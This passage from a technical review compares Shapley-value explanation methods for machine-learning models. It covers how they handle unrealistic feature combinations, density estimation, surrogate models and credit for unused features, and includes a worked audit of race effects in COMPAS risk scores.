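The repair also works better in one direction than in the other, because age determines life stage but life stage only narrows down age. In an appendix, Lee and colleagues consider a similar pair in which the second feature is half the first, rounded up. When only the second feature is known, they draw the first feature's value from everyone, which allows combinations that break the rule. Their formal definition would exclude these combinations, and additional domain constraints can correct them.

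### What the RelShap tests found

The main test used age and life stage. For realistic inputs, the model's output depended only on whether age exceeded 50. For inputs where age and life stage were inconsistent, the output also included a term that depended on life stage, which Lee and colleagues increased in steps. Kernel SHAP used inconsistent inputs in 31.8% of coalitions, and it ranked life stage first more often as the term grew. ManifoldShap used them in 5.1% and conditional SHAP in 4.8%, because both had to estimate which inputs were realistic, and both still ranked life stage first for a substantial share of people. RelShap never used inconsistent inputs and always gave age the larger attribution.

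RelShap had been given the exact rule that triggered the extra term, so it was certain in advance that the term would not affect its attributions. The choice of model also helped RelShap. When one column determines another, RelShap tends to move credit from the determined column to the determining one. In the rounding example, suppose the first feature ranges evenly from 1 to 8 and the model outputs only the second feature. For the target (8, 4), marginal SHAP gives (0, 1.5), but RelShap gives (0.75, 0.75). If the test model had used life stage and ignored age, RelShap would have credited age as well.

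Lee and colleagues then counted violations in nine data sets. When they checked only functional dependencies, the share of coalitions that broke at least one rule ranged from about 5% in a small university database to over 94% in a standard set of supplier data. Enforcing the rules often changed the explanations. On average, the old and new top-three lists shared slightly more than half of the features that appeared on either list, which is roughly the overlap left when one of the three is replaced. Their random baseline changed the lists only slightly less. These data sets have no known correct attributions, so the results show how much the rules matter but not whether the new explanations are better. The researchers also did not test whether people find the new explanations more useful.

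Some of the violated rules may not be real. The program found 426 dependencies among the 22 features of the supplier data, and in 106 of them a single column determined another. This is the number we would expect if five columns had a different value for every supplier, so that each determined the other 21, and if nation determined region. Only the rule that nation determines region is a fact about the world. Under the other rules, revealing an exact sales total would fix every other feature, which again divides the credit without regard to what the model uses. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that false dependencies in small data sets would distort the explanations, and they rely on users to remove them.

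The search can also miss real rules. In the children example, neither column determines the other, because people without a child at school may or may not have children, and people with children may or may not have one at school. The program would therefore find no dependency and derive no domain constraint from the data. Someone would have to declare the rule in the database or the query. RelShap could then exclude (1,0) and would give A and B the same attributions as ManifoldShap does with its three-combination region.

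One advantage of rules over a density threshold is that a rare applicant who breaks no rule can still receive an explanation. But rules let through every hybrid that is merely improbable, such as a teenager with a very long arrest record.

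## How is plausibility estimated, and how much do its errors matter?

Written rules can't determine whether a merely improbable hybrid counts as realistic, so that has to be judged from data. In practice, a second model, fitted alongside the one being explained, either scores how common each hybrid is or estimates v(S) directly.

### A density from a classifier

Joint Baseline Shapley needs a density for every hybrid. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh and colleagues get it from a classifier that separates real rows from artificial ones. They call the artificial rows noise and draw them from a distribution with a known density q. The classifier trains on equal numbers of real and noise rows. If it learns the correct probabilities, its output for an input is the chance that the input is real:

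c = p / (p + q)

Multiplying both sides by p + q gives cp + cq = p, so cq = p(1 − c), and therefore:

p = q × c / (1 − c)

The last factor is the odds that the input is real. In the children example, suppose the noise contains all four combinations equally often, so q = 0.25. A perfect classifier outputs 0.643 for (1,1). That is odds of 1.8, and multiplying by 0.25 gives the true share of 45%. For (0,1) it outputs 0.286, or odds of 0.4, which gives 10%. For the impossible (1,0) it outputs 0.

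Small errors in c matter most near 0 and 1. If c rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the estimated density grows by 4%, but if it rises from 0.98 to 0.99, the estimated density doubles. With many features, artificial rows are usually easy to recognise, so most values of c are close to 0 or 1.

Yeh and colleagues clip c to between 0.01 and 0.99 in their census experiment for numerical stability. The odds then lie between 1/99 and 99, so when q is constant, the largest possible density is 99 × 99 = 9,801 times the smallest. In the earlier example with 20 features, the densities at the mean and at a typical person differ by a factor of about 22,000, which is more than this clipping allows. Clipping would therefore distort even comparisons between ordinary inputs.

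Clipping also gives every input a positive density. The impossible person in the children example now has a density of 0.25/99, or about 0.0025. If the model outputs −5 for that person, target A's Joint Baseline attributions barely change from (0.225, 0.225), but if it outputs −500, they become (−0.41, 0.86). The robustness guarantee holds for the estimated density, so it doesn't rule out large effects from impossible inputs.

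The choice of noise causes a further problem. Yeh and colleagues treat q as a constant, which they can then ignore. But they make the noise by taking a real row and replacing a random subset of its features with the reference values, and this does not produce every hybrid equally often. In the children example with the reference (0,0), the noise would have these shares:

| Input | Share of real people | Share of noise | Odds from a perfect classifier |
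|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 45% | 61.25% | 0.73 |
| (0,1) | 10% | 16.25% | 0.62 |
| (1,0) | 0% | 11.25% | 0 |
| (1,1) | 45% | 11.25% | 4 |

If we ignore q and treat the odds as densities, (1,1) appears more than five times as common as (0,0), when they are actually equally common. Similarly, (0,1) appears almost as common as (0,0), when it is actually less than a quarter as common.

The census experiment uses the average person as its reference, but no real person has the average value of a yes/no column such as sex. A good classifier could therefore recognise every hybrid that takes its value for sex from the reference, even if the rest of the row is ordinary.

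A classifier can also filter inputs directly, as Taufiq and colleagues do for ManifoldShap in their tests on data about criminal defendants and US communities. A cutoff of c = 0.5 keeps the inputs where the density of real data exceeds that of the noise, so the plausible region again depends on how the analyst makes the noise.

### Kernel density estimates and autoencoders

Taufiq and colleagues describe two other ways to score an input. One is a kernel density estimate, which places a small, smooth bump on every row of the table and adds up their heights at the input. Choosing the width of the bumps, called the bandwidth, involves the same trade-off as in Aas and colleagues' donor weights, because narrow bumps follow individual rows and wide ones blur real patterns.

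With enough data, this method can recover almost any smooth density, but the amount needed grows quickly with the number of features d. The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of rows. Halving that error takes about 11 times as many rows with 10 features, 64 times as many with 20, and more than 11,000 times as many with 50. Scoring each input also requires a pass through the whole table. A faster version only determines whether the density is above a threshold, and allows mistakes for inputs whose density is close to the threshold.

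For tables with many columns, Taufiq and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each row into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the row from them. The trained network gives each input a score that is never higher than the logarithm of the input's density under the network's own model of the data. Any input that scores above a fixed threshold therefore has a modelled log density above that threshold too, so the region containing these inputs is cautious if the model is accurate.

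This caution doesn't apply if the threshold is set from the scores themselves, for example at their 1st percentile on held-out rows. The region then holds about 99% of the data by construction. It can still have the wrong shape, because the gap between score and density varies from input to input.

A percentile cutoff is easy to check on real rows. With 1,000 held-out rows, the 1st percentile is roughly the tenth-lowest score, and the share of real people outside the region would typically be between 0.7% and 1.3%. But we can't use held-out rows to measure how many impossible inputs the region includes, because those rows are all real.

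### How much do density errors change the attributions?

A percentile threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so if an estimator doubles every density, the threshold doubles too and the region stays the same. Joint Baseline Shapley uses the densities themselves, so any error that changes their relative sizes changes the attributions.

Taufiq and colleagues compared the two methods on a 50-feature version of their simulation with highly correlated features, in which the model uses only feature 1 on realistic inputs. They trained the autoencoder for different numbers of passes through the data (epochs), and also tried the exact density. For 500 points, they recorded how often feature 1 received the largest attribution:

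| Density estimate | Density error | ManifoldShap | Joint Baseline Shapley, random version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 395.1 | 79.9% | 17.5% |
| 50 epochs | 220.0 | 78.5% | 15.0% |
| 200 epochs | 63.7 | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| Exact density | 0 | 81.0% | 13.1% |

ManifoldShap hardly changed. Joint Baseline Shapley varied more, but its score was low even with the exact density, and the worst density estimate gave its best result. It fails here because it explains the product of the model's output and the density, so better density estimation would not fix this. The test records only which feature ranked first, so it could miss large changes in attribution sizes.

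A threshold does have a weakness of its own, which is that a small error can have a large effect once it carries an input across the cutoff. Consider the children model that outputs −5 for (1,0), and suppose an estimator smooths the data by assuming that each recorded value has a small chance of being wrong. This assumption gives the impossible person a positive density. For target A, with a fixed ManifoldShap threshold of 4%, the attributions are:

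| Assumed error per value | Estimated share of (1,0) | Joint Baseline Shapley | ManifoldShap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | (0.225, 0.225) | (0.55, 0) |
| 2% | 1.8% | (0.173, 0.261) | (0.55, 0) |
| 5% | 4.3% | (0.099, 0.314) | (−0.80, 1.35) |

Joint Baseline Shapley gets worse gradually, while ManifoldShap is unaffected until the estimate passes 4% and then has the full distortion of marginal SHAP. A threshold based on held-out scores would prevent the mistake here, because even the rarest combination among real people, (0,1), has an estimated share of 13%.

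### Estimating v(S) without a density

Frye and colleagues developed two ways to estimate conditional SHAP's v(S) with neural networks.

The first is a conditional sampler, which generates complete rows that should agree with the target on S. It starts with an autoencoder like the one above. A second encoder receives only the features in S, with −1 in place of the others, and is trained to produce a compressed description similar to the first encoder's. To estimate v(S), the program draws descriptions from the second encoder, decodes them into rows and averages the model's outputs on those rows.

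The second is a masked surrogate, a network that predicts the model's output from the features in S alone. For each training row, the program hides a random set of features and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and the model's prediction for the whole row. The mean minimises the average squared difference, so the ideal surrogate outputs the conditional average.

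The same squared difference can score any estimate of v(S) on held-out rows, even though nobody knows the true conditional average. Its expected value has two parts:

average of ( f(x) − estimated v(S) )² = unavoidable part + average of ( true v(S) − estimated v(S) )²

The unavoidable part exists because the features in S don't fully determine the prediction. It is the same for every method, so the most accurate estimate has the lowest score. Frye and colleagues also used this score to choose the sizes and settings of their networks.

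They could work out the unavoidable part for one data set, in which a random forest predicts LSD use from ten yes/no questions about other drugs:

| Method | Score | Score above the minimum | Typical error in v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.0634 | 0.0198 | 14 percentage points |
| Conditional sampler | 0.0536 | 0.0100 | 10 percentage points |
| Masked surrogate | 0.0441 | 0.0005 | 2 percentage points |
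| Averages over matching rows | 0.0436 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the square root of the one before it. Marginal SHAP estimates a different quantity, so its 14 points are not all error. The surrogate also had the best score on the abalone, census and handwritten-digit data, varied less between training runs, and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision. However, each new model requires a new surrogate, whereas one sampler can be used to explain any number of models trained on the same data.

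A more basic flaw is that the rows the sampler generates are not guaranteed to match the target on S. Yeh and colleagues trained a sampler on small colour photographs and found that it changed parts of the image that should have stayed fixed, including a dog's right ear and the colour of a truck. Pasting the target's values back over S would restore the match but create a new kind of hybrid, part real and part generated.

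In Yeh and colleagues' photograph experiment, the surrogate took about 40 times as long to train as the classifier behind Joint Baseline Shapley. However, computing the attributions took about 1,800 seconds per image with either method, or 25 hours for the 50 images in their evaluation, so the faster training saves only about 3% of the total time.

### When a surrogate memorises the table

A surrogate with unlimited flexibility has the same problem with unique values as cohort Shapley. In Yeh and colleagues' proof, the surrogate must return the same output for all rows that share the same values on S, and its training error is lowest when that output is their average prediction.

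They illustrate this with the target (3, −3, 10), where the third feature is an outlier that the model ignores. With a nearest-neighbour surrogate, feature 3 still received more credit than the average of the other two features, even with 100,000 rows of data. When they instead sampled from a smoothed density estimate, the credit for feature 3 fell to nearly zero once the data had more than 10,000 rows. The test is severe because no realistic sample contains a value ten standard deviations from the mean.

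In practice, surrogates don't fully memorise their training rows because their designers regularise them by limiting the network's size, stopping training early or choosing settings by the error on held-out rows. Some memorising can remain. In the census experiment, the surrogate's error was 0.0136 on the training rows and 0.0278 on held-out rows.

Regularisation replaces missing data with an assumption, usually that v(S) changes smoothly. This can greatly reduce the error in Zhao and colleagues' example of an outlier on an irrelevant feature, where the correct v({1}) is 0 but exact matching gives 10 with any number of rows. A surrogate restricted to a straight line would typically be off by about 5 with 100 rows and by about 0.5 with 10,000. The error shrinks because a straight line is the correct shape for this model. If the true relationship curved beyond the range of the data, more rows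 would not remove the error.

### Tabular foundation models

Fitting a separate regression for each coalition is usually more accurate than training one surrogate for all of them, but ten features require about a thousand regressions. TabPFN, the pre-trained network behind ExplainerPFN, removes the training step. In February 2026, Olsen and Christensen used it to estimate v(S) in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. For each coalition S, they gave TabPFN the columns in S as inputs and the explained model's predictions as outcomes, then used TabPFN's prediction for the target as v(S).

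The researchers first simulated eight normally distributed features, with 1,000 training rows and 250 rows to explain. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. Methods that assumed normally distributed data were even more accurate, but they lost much of their accuracy on data from a skewed distribution. With TabPFN, computing all the values took 210 seconds on a graphics processor, or 64 seconds when it made one prediction per row instead of averaging eight.

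On real data, they used held-out squared error, as Frye and colleagues had done:

| Data set | Features | Marginal SHAP | TabPFN | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8 | 9.144 | 1.142 | 1.180 |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.126 |
| Wine | 11 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 |
| Census income | 14 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 0.026 |

For abalone, TabPFN took about four minutes and the runner-up, a conditional sampler, nearly 12 hours. The times are not strictly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on ordinary processors. For the census data, TabPFN took about three days instead of 35, and a version with a single prediction per row scored the same in under 11 hours. TabPFN had no speed advantage on the diabetes data, where ordinary linear regressions scored 0.126 in two seconds.

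Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as "only marginally worse" where it does not perform best. That description fits the census data but not the wine data, where its error was 82% higher than that of separate random forests. TabPFN achieved only about a fifth of the forests' improvement over marginal SHAP. The explained model was itself a random forest, whose output changes in steps, and TabPFN does better with smooth models. The researchers recommend choosing a regression method that resembles the explained model, so an analyst needs to know something about a model that these methods otherwise treat as a black box.

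The number of coalitions also limits the approach. The census data has 14 features, so it requires 16,384 sets of predictions, one for each coalition. Olsen and Christensen tried giving TabPFN one table for all coalitions and leaving the columns for absent features blank. On the abalone data this raised the error from about 1.1 to more than 5, probably because TabPFN's training data rarely had entire columns missing. Adding examples with blank columns to the table helped, but was slower and still generally less accurate than separate predictions.

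### Confidence intervals that fail when features are correlated

An error score describes an estimator's average accuracy, but an analyst may also want to know how uncertain a particular attribution is. In September 2026, Gnasso proposed confidence intervals for conditional Shapley importance, but they apply to a feature's importance across the whole population, not to its attribution for one prediction. This importance is the feature's share of the variance in the model's predictions, the same quantity as the Shapley effects behind the squared version of cohort Shapley.

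The method splits the data into three parts. For the rows in each part, it fits a Gaussian copula to the other two, draws absent features from it and averages the model's outputs to estimate v(S). The importance depends on the squared difference between v(S) and the prediction. If the model's output has variance σ² across draws, the noise in an average of B independent draws makes the squared difference too large by σ²/B on average. Gnasso removes this bias by dividing the draws into two independent halves, calculating the difference from each half and multiplying the two differences instead of squaring one. The interval is then calculated from how much the result varies between rows.

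A 95% interval should contain the true importance in 95% of repeated samples. In 100 simulations with 500 rows and five independent features, the intervals contained it 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, their rates fell to 73% and 68%.

More data made this worse. A second simulation with the same correlation gave the following results for the first feature:

| Rows | Actual spread of the estimates | Average reported standard error | Intervals containing the true value |
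|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 46% |

The estimates were right on average but stopped becoming more precise, while the reported standard error continued to shrink, so an analyst who collected more data would become more confident without good reason. Using the wrong type of copula also worsened the results. The rates were 80% and 88% for two features whose dependence was strongest among low values, a pattern that a Gaussian copula can't represent.

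The intervals are therefore most reliable for independent features, where conditional and marginal SHAP coincide and nobody needs to estimate a conditional distribution. When features have correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends reporting one importance for the group or using a bootstrap to measure the uncertainty. But the paper's own California housing example reports latitude and longitude separately, and does the same for bedrooms and households. Both pairs are that strongly correlated, so their intervals are probably too narrow.

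### A second model with the same weakness

A density estimate, a classifier or a surrogate is itself a fitted model, usually trained on the same rows as the model being explained. The case against marginal SHAP, that a fitted model's output is unreliable far from its training data, therefore applies to it too, because it is applied to the inputs for which those rows provide the least information.

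The circularity is only partial. Recognising that an input is far from all the data is easier than predicting the right output for it, and a filter only has to rank inputs correctly by plausibility. A district that resembles no real district on several features is easy to reject, and much of the worst distortion comes from such inputs. Inputs near the edge of the data are harder to judge, because a rare combination of features can look like an impossible one.

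Suppose that in the children example only 0.5% of people have children but none at school, and the remaining 99.5% divide equally between (0,0) and (1,1). An estimator that allows a 5% chance of error in each value gives this rare group an estimated share of 5.2% and the impossible combination 4.7%. Both inputs are one change away from the same two large groups, so the smoothing gives them almost the same share. Without smoothing, the estimator would separate them correctly, but it would also rule out every possible combination missing from the sample.

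Mase and colleagues doubt, with good reason, that anyone can find the edge of a distribution from a sample. If a combination of feature values never appears in 10,000 randomly sampled people, its true frequency could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), or up to 3,000 people in a population of ten million.

Average error scores don't reveal mistakes at the edge either, because few held-out rows lie there. When Yeh and colleagues altered the surrogate in the census experiment to hide more than half of the credit for sex, its held-out error changed only from 0.0278 to 0.0277. An auditor who relied on that score would have accepted either version. A company that supplies both a model and the surrogate used to explain it can therefore hide a bias in either one.

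An analyst can check whether an explanation depends on inputs of uncertain plausibility by recomputing it with another threshold or estimator and seeing how much the attributions change. Listing the hybrid inputs near the cutoff that have the most extreme outputs shows which ones cause the change. Subject experts can then judge whether those inputs could occur.

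## Should a feature the model never uses receive credit?

Most of the methods that avoid unrealistic inputs can give credit to a feature the model does not use, because dependent features carry information about each other. If a lending model uses income but not home ownership, learning that an applicant owns a home still changes the output we expect, since homeowners tend to earn more. Conditional SHAP and cohort Shapley measure such changes, so home ownership receives credit. Marginal SHAP gives it zero, but it combines the applicant's home with the incomes of people who could not have bought it.

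### Why the two aims conflict

Janzing and colleagues give a simple example in which two binary features always have the same value, 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half, and the model f = x₁ uses only the first. The average prediction is 0.5. For a target with both features equal to 1, revealing either feature raises the expected prediction to 1, so conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25. Marginal SHAP gives the first feature 0.5 and the second 0, but it runs the model on (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur.

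Any value function that uses only realistic inputs faces this conflict. A second model, g = x₂, ignores feature 1 but has the same output as f for every real person, so a method that runs the models only on realistic inputs must give both the same attributions. If unused features must receive zero, feature 2 receives zero because f ignores it, and feature 1 receives zero because g ignores it. The attributions then add up to 0, but efficiency requires 0.5. A method must therefore give up realistic inputs, zero credit for unused features, or efficiency.

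The argument applies when the other features determine one feature exactly. When the dependence is weaker, the aims are sometimes compatible. For instance, ManifoldShap gives an unused feature zero credit if that feature doesn't affect which inputs count as realistic.

### Setting an input and observing it

Janzing and colleagues consider this credit a mistake that comes from confusing observing a feature's value with setting it. Suppose family wealth, which the data do not record, affects both home ownership and income. If we observe that people own homes, we expect higher incomes and therefore higher outputs from the model. But if someone changes the home-ownership entry on every form from "no" to "yes", the incomes on the forms stay the same, and so do the outputs. Conditional SHAP corresponds to observing the entries and marginal SHAP to setting them. Setting them doesn't require knowing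 how wealth, home ownership and income affect each other in the world, because the only causal relationship involved is between the model's inputs and its output.

Janzing and colleagues also compared marginal and conditional SHAP on linear models, where they defined a feature's true attribution as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. In one test, they repeatedly picked four of 561 smartphone-sensor measurements and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. Marginal SHAP came closer to the true attributions, but this mostly follows from the definition, because marginal SHAP on a linear model is calculated with the same formula.

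### Conditions on the model

Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar conclusion from the axioms. They want the axioms to apply to the model itself, so that a feature receives zero credit if changing its value never changes the model's output. In their example, a model has two features, x and y, and outputs y². Almost everyone has the values (1,1) or (1,2), in equal numbers, so the average output is about 2.5. The output to be explained is 25, for a very rare person with the values (5,5). Either value alone identifies this person, so conditional SHAP gives x and y about 11.25 each, although the model ignores x. An auditor who had required the model to ignore x could wrongly conclude that the model did not comply.

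Features the model does use can also receive misleading credit. In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y and the data contain the rows (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) equally often. Raising y from 0 to 1 for a person with x = 1 raises the prediction from 100 to 101, but y's attribution falls from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because everyone with y = 0 in these data has x = 1, so knowing that y is 0 implies a high prediction, whereas x can be 0 or 1 when y is 1.

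Sundararajan and Najmi prove that baseline Shapley is the only method that meets a set of conditions on the model, apart from some technical requirements. The conditions include additivity, symmetry and zero credit for unused features. Linear changes of units must also leave the attributions unchanged, and if raising a feature never lowers the model's output, raising it must never lower that feature's attribution. None of these conditions involves the distribution of the data. The theorem therefore supports baseline Shapley as a description of the model, but it has no bearing on whether the inputs used in the calculation are realistic.

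### Advice for a rejected applicant

An applicant rejected by a bank gains nothing by changing an entry the model ignores. Mase and colleagues, who defend giving credit to unused features, agree that suggesting such a change would be bad advice.

A real change in a feature the model ignores can still help an applicant if it affects a feature the model uses. For example, a model may ignore education but use income, and a new qualification may lead to a higher income. Marginal SHAP leaves out this indirect effect. Conditional SHAP includes it but mixes it with associations that no action by the applicant would change.

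Credit for a feature that the model does use, such as age, may be just as unhelpful to an applicant who cannot change it. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a reference input that shares the applicant's values on all unchangeable features. Baseline Shapley then gives those features zero credit and divides the difference between the two predictions among the others. This makes the explanation more relevant to the applicant, although the inputs that combine the applicant's values with the reference's may still be unrealistic.

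### Race in the COMPAS scores

To audit models for discrimination, Mase and colleagues want a method that can give credit to a protected feature, such as race or gender, even if the model never received it. In redlining, for example, a lender refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods because of who lives there, and its model can do this without using race as an input. Marginal SHAP would then give race zero credit, however closely the neighbourhoods follow racial lines.

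Mase and colleagues tried this with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending using a secret formula that did not include race. The data come from a 2016 investigation by Angwin and colleagues and cover 5,278 Black and White defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS put each defendant in one of ten risk bands, and Mase and colleagues counted the top six as a prediction of reoffending. The actual outcome was whether police arrested the defendant for another crime within two years. The analysis used five features, including race and gender.

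With predictions and outcomes coded as 0 or 1, these were the average attributions for race:

| Quantity explained | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | −0.101 | +0.067 |
| Actual outcome | −0.048 | +0.032 |
| Residual (outcome minus prediction) | +0.054 | −0.036 |

The first two rows come from Mase and colleagues' 2021 paper and the last from the 2023 version, so the subtraction is off by 0.001. Learning that a defendant was Black raised the expected prediction by about twice as much as it raised the expected rate of new arrests. The negative residual means that Black defendants reoffended less often than the predictions implied, while White defendants reoffended more often.

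To measure the uncertainty, Mase and colleagues ran the Bayesian bootstrap 1,000 times. The average effects of race on the residual remained clearly negative for Black defendants and clearly positive for White ones, among both men and women. The bootstrap doesn't account for training uncertainty, but this matters less here because the training data for COMPAS came from elsewhere. Gender had a larger average effect for women (−0.082) than for men (+0.020).

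The group results hardly required Shapley values, because the average residual was +0.054 for White defendants and −0.035 for Black defendants, almost the same as the average attributions for race. Cohort Shapley adds an attribution for each person. For example, race raised the prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White one. These individual attributions are less certain than the averages, and Mase and colleagues plotted bootstrap results for one defendant, an extreme case they chose after seeing the data.

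### Disputes about the COMPAS data

Angwin and colleagues considered COMPAS biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to receive a high-risk prediction, and White defendants who did reoffend were more likely to receive a low-risk one. Critics replied that a fair tool should instead make high-risk predictions that are equally reliable for both groups. When the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both standards, because the quantities are linked:

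false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − r) / r × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, r is the share of high-risk predictions that are correct, and m is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. Suppose r is 60% and m is 40% in both groups. The false positive rate is then 40% for a group in which half the people reoffend and about 27% for a group in which 40% do.

Mase and colleagues also review other objections. Some critics doubt that the defendants were at the stage of the legal process for which COMPAS was designed. In 2020, Rudin and colleagues found no evidence that the scores depended on race except through age and criminal history. They also found that a model using only age would produce similar racial differences in error rates. Mase and colleagues call the data "likely inadequate" for judging the merits of COMPAS but use them because they are a familiar benchmark.

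A race effect on the residual can arise even when risk estimates are perfectly accurate, because the tool turns a probability into a yes/no prediction. Suppose it correctly estimates every defendant's risk as either 40% or 60%, and predicts reoffending only for those at 60%. Their average residual is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, while for the others it is 0.4 − 0 = +0.4. If a larger share of Black defendants than of other defendants have the higher risk, for whatever reason, Black defendants will have a lower average residual.

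The attributions also don't show that race caused anyone's score, because cohort Shapley doesn't estimate how a score would change if a feature were different. COMPAS used more information than the five features in the analysis, and Mase and colleagues warn that including a missing variable could change the size or sign of an effect. They draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. A race effect of this size is a good reason to investigate a tool, but it isn't enough to establish discrimination.

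### Adding features can dilute the credit

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP a "catch-22". Marginal SHAP needs unrealistic inputs. In their example, a table has columns for x₁, x₂ and the product x₁x₂. When the calculation fixes the first two columns and takes the third from another row, the third value is almost certainly not the product of the first two.

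Conditional SHAP avoids such inputs, but someone has to model how the features depend on one another and decide which features to include. The second decision matters because an ignored feature can receive credit, and this credit comes at the expense of others. Kumar and colleagues show what happens when an analyst adds an exact copy of a feature B to an analysis that also contains a feature A:

without the copy: φ_B = ½ × (change when B comes first) + ½ × (change when B follows A)

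with the copy: φ_B = ⅓ × (change when B comes first) + ⅙ × (change when B follows A)

The weights fall because B adds nothing once the copy has revealed the same information. Suppose a model's prediction for an applicant is 16 points above average. Revealing ethnicity raises the expected prediction by 12 points if it comes first and by 6 if income is already known. Revealing income raises it by 10 points if it comes first and by 4 after ethnicity. The attributions then depend on how many columns, such as district or first language, happen to match ethnicity exactly:

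| Features in the analysis | Income | Ethnicity | Each matching column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and ethnicity | 7 | 9 | none |
| One matching column added | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Eight matching columns added | 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The model and its predictions are the same in every row, but ethnicity goes from having the largest attribution to having one of the smallest. A company auditing itself could choose its features to produce this drop. Adding up the credit for ethnicity and its copies exposes the dilution, although the sum rises from 9 to 10 and then to 11.4. Treating the matching columns as a single feature restores the original 9. Grouping is easy for exact copies, but real stand-ins for ethnicity match it only partly, and analysts may disagree about which ones to group.

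Marginal SHAP does not have this problem with unused copies, but it can hide ethnicity more completely, because ethnicity receives zero credit if the model uses district instead. An auditor could therefore report both, using marginal SHAP to find the columns the model uses and a conditional method to find the protected features those columns help predict.

### Settling credit with causal knowledge

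If we know which features cause which, we may not have to divide credit between them equally. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep conditional SHAP's v(S) but drop the symmetry axiom. They average only over orders of revealing the features that agree with the known causal relationships, rather than over every order. Usually this means that causes are revealed before their effects. The method works with partial causal knowledge, and with none it reduces to conditional SHAP.

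For the two identical features and the model f = x₁, conditional SHAP gives (0.25, 0.25). The asymmetric attributions are (0.5, 0) if feature 1 causes feature 2, and (0, 0.5) if feature 2 causes feature 1. In the second case, the feature that the model ignores gets all the credit. Frye, Rowat and Feige also let users place effects before causes to emphasise immediate causes, so the user's choice of order determines whether the unused feature gets all the credit or none.

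They tested the method on a neural network that predicts income from US census data, placing age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a relatively small attribution in ordinary conditional SHAP but the largest in the asymmetric version, which credited it with roughly 3% of the network's accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and because it came before them, it received the credit for the information it shares with them. This credit still measures association, because the causal knowledge affects only the order. An early feature therefore also receives credit for associations it doesn't cause.

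*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) cites the causal Shapley values that Heskes, Sijben and colleagues proposed in 2020, which change v(S) instead of the order. The calculation sets the features in S to the target's values in a causal model of the world, and the effects spread to other features. An ignored feature can receive credit only if it causes a feature that the model uses. Education could receive credit for its effect on income, whereas home ownership would receive none if it is related to income only through family wealth.

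This addresses the question many applicants and auditors have in mind, but it requires a causal model that they may not agree on. Kumar and colleagues consider the sensitivity of asymmetric Shapley values to prior causal knowledge a significant limitation. The causal relationships involving race and gender are often disputed. The debate continues, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context.

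### When every input is realistic

SHAP can give surprising results even when the features are independent. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, assume that every combination of values is equally likely. No hybrid is then unrealistic, and marginal and conditional SHAP are identical. One of their examples is a small decision tree with two yes/no features:

| Input | Model's output |
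|---|---|
| (0,0) | −0.5 |
| (0,1) | 1.5 |
| (1,0) | 1 |
| (1,1), the target | 1 |

When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, so feature 1 alone guarantees the target's prediction. Yet SHAP gives feature 1 an attribution of 0 and feature 2 an attribution of 0.25. The average output is 0.75. Revealing feature 1 first raises it to 1, a change of +0.25. Revealing feature 2 first raises it to 1.25, and revealing feature 1 then lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. Feature 1's attribution is the average of these two changes, which cancel out.

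Létoffé and colleagues call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction. Feature 2 is irrelevant in this sense, but the model uses it when feature 1 is 0, so the example doesn't violate the unused-feature property. SHAP also correctly measures what it is meant to measure, which is how the features account for the prediction's difference from the average. But a reader who takes an attribution of 0 to mean that feature 1 did not matter would be badly wrong, and using realistic inputs does not prevent this mistake.

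They propose replacing the average output with a test of whether the prediction is certain:

v(S) = 1 if every input with the target's values on S has the same output as the target, and 0 otherwise

For numerical predictions, the user chooses how close two predictions must be to count as the same. The paper sets this tolerance at 0.5, which would make 1.5 count as the same as 1, so the example needs a slightly smaller one. In the example, v(S) is 1 for the coalitions {1} and {1,2} and 0 for the other two, so the attributions are (1, 0). Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this rule a feature receives zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

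The new attributions are never negative and add up to 1, so unlike the old ones, they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction, or by how much. They can also be harder to compute. For some families of classifiers with fast exact algorithms for ordinary SHAP, computing the new ones is NP-hard, which means no fast method is known.

A newer version that needs less computation sets v(S) to the share of inputs that have the same output as the target, so existing SHAP software can compute it. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on all 112 possible inputs to six small decision trees. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of them. The newer version did so for none, though it lacks the guarantee. Earlier work had used these trees to demonstrate SHAP's failures, so the 43 errors are weak evidence of how common the problem is in practice.

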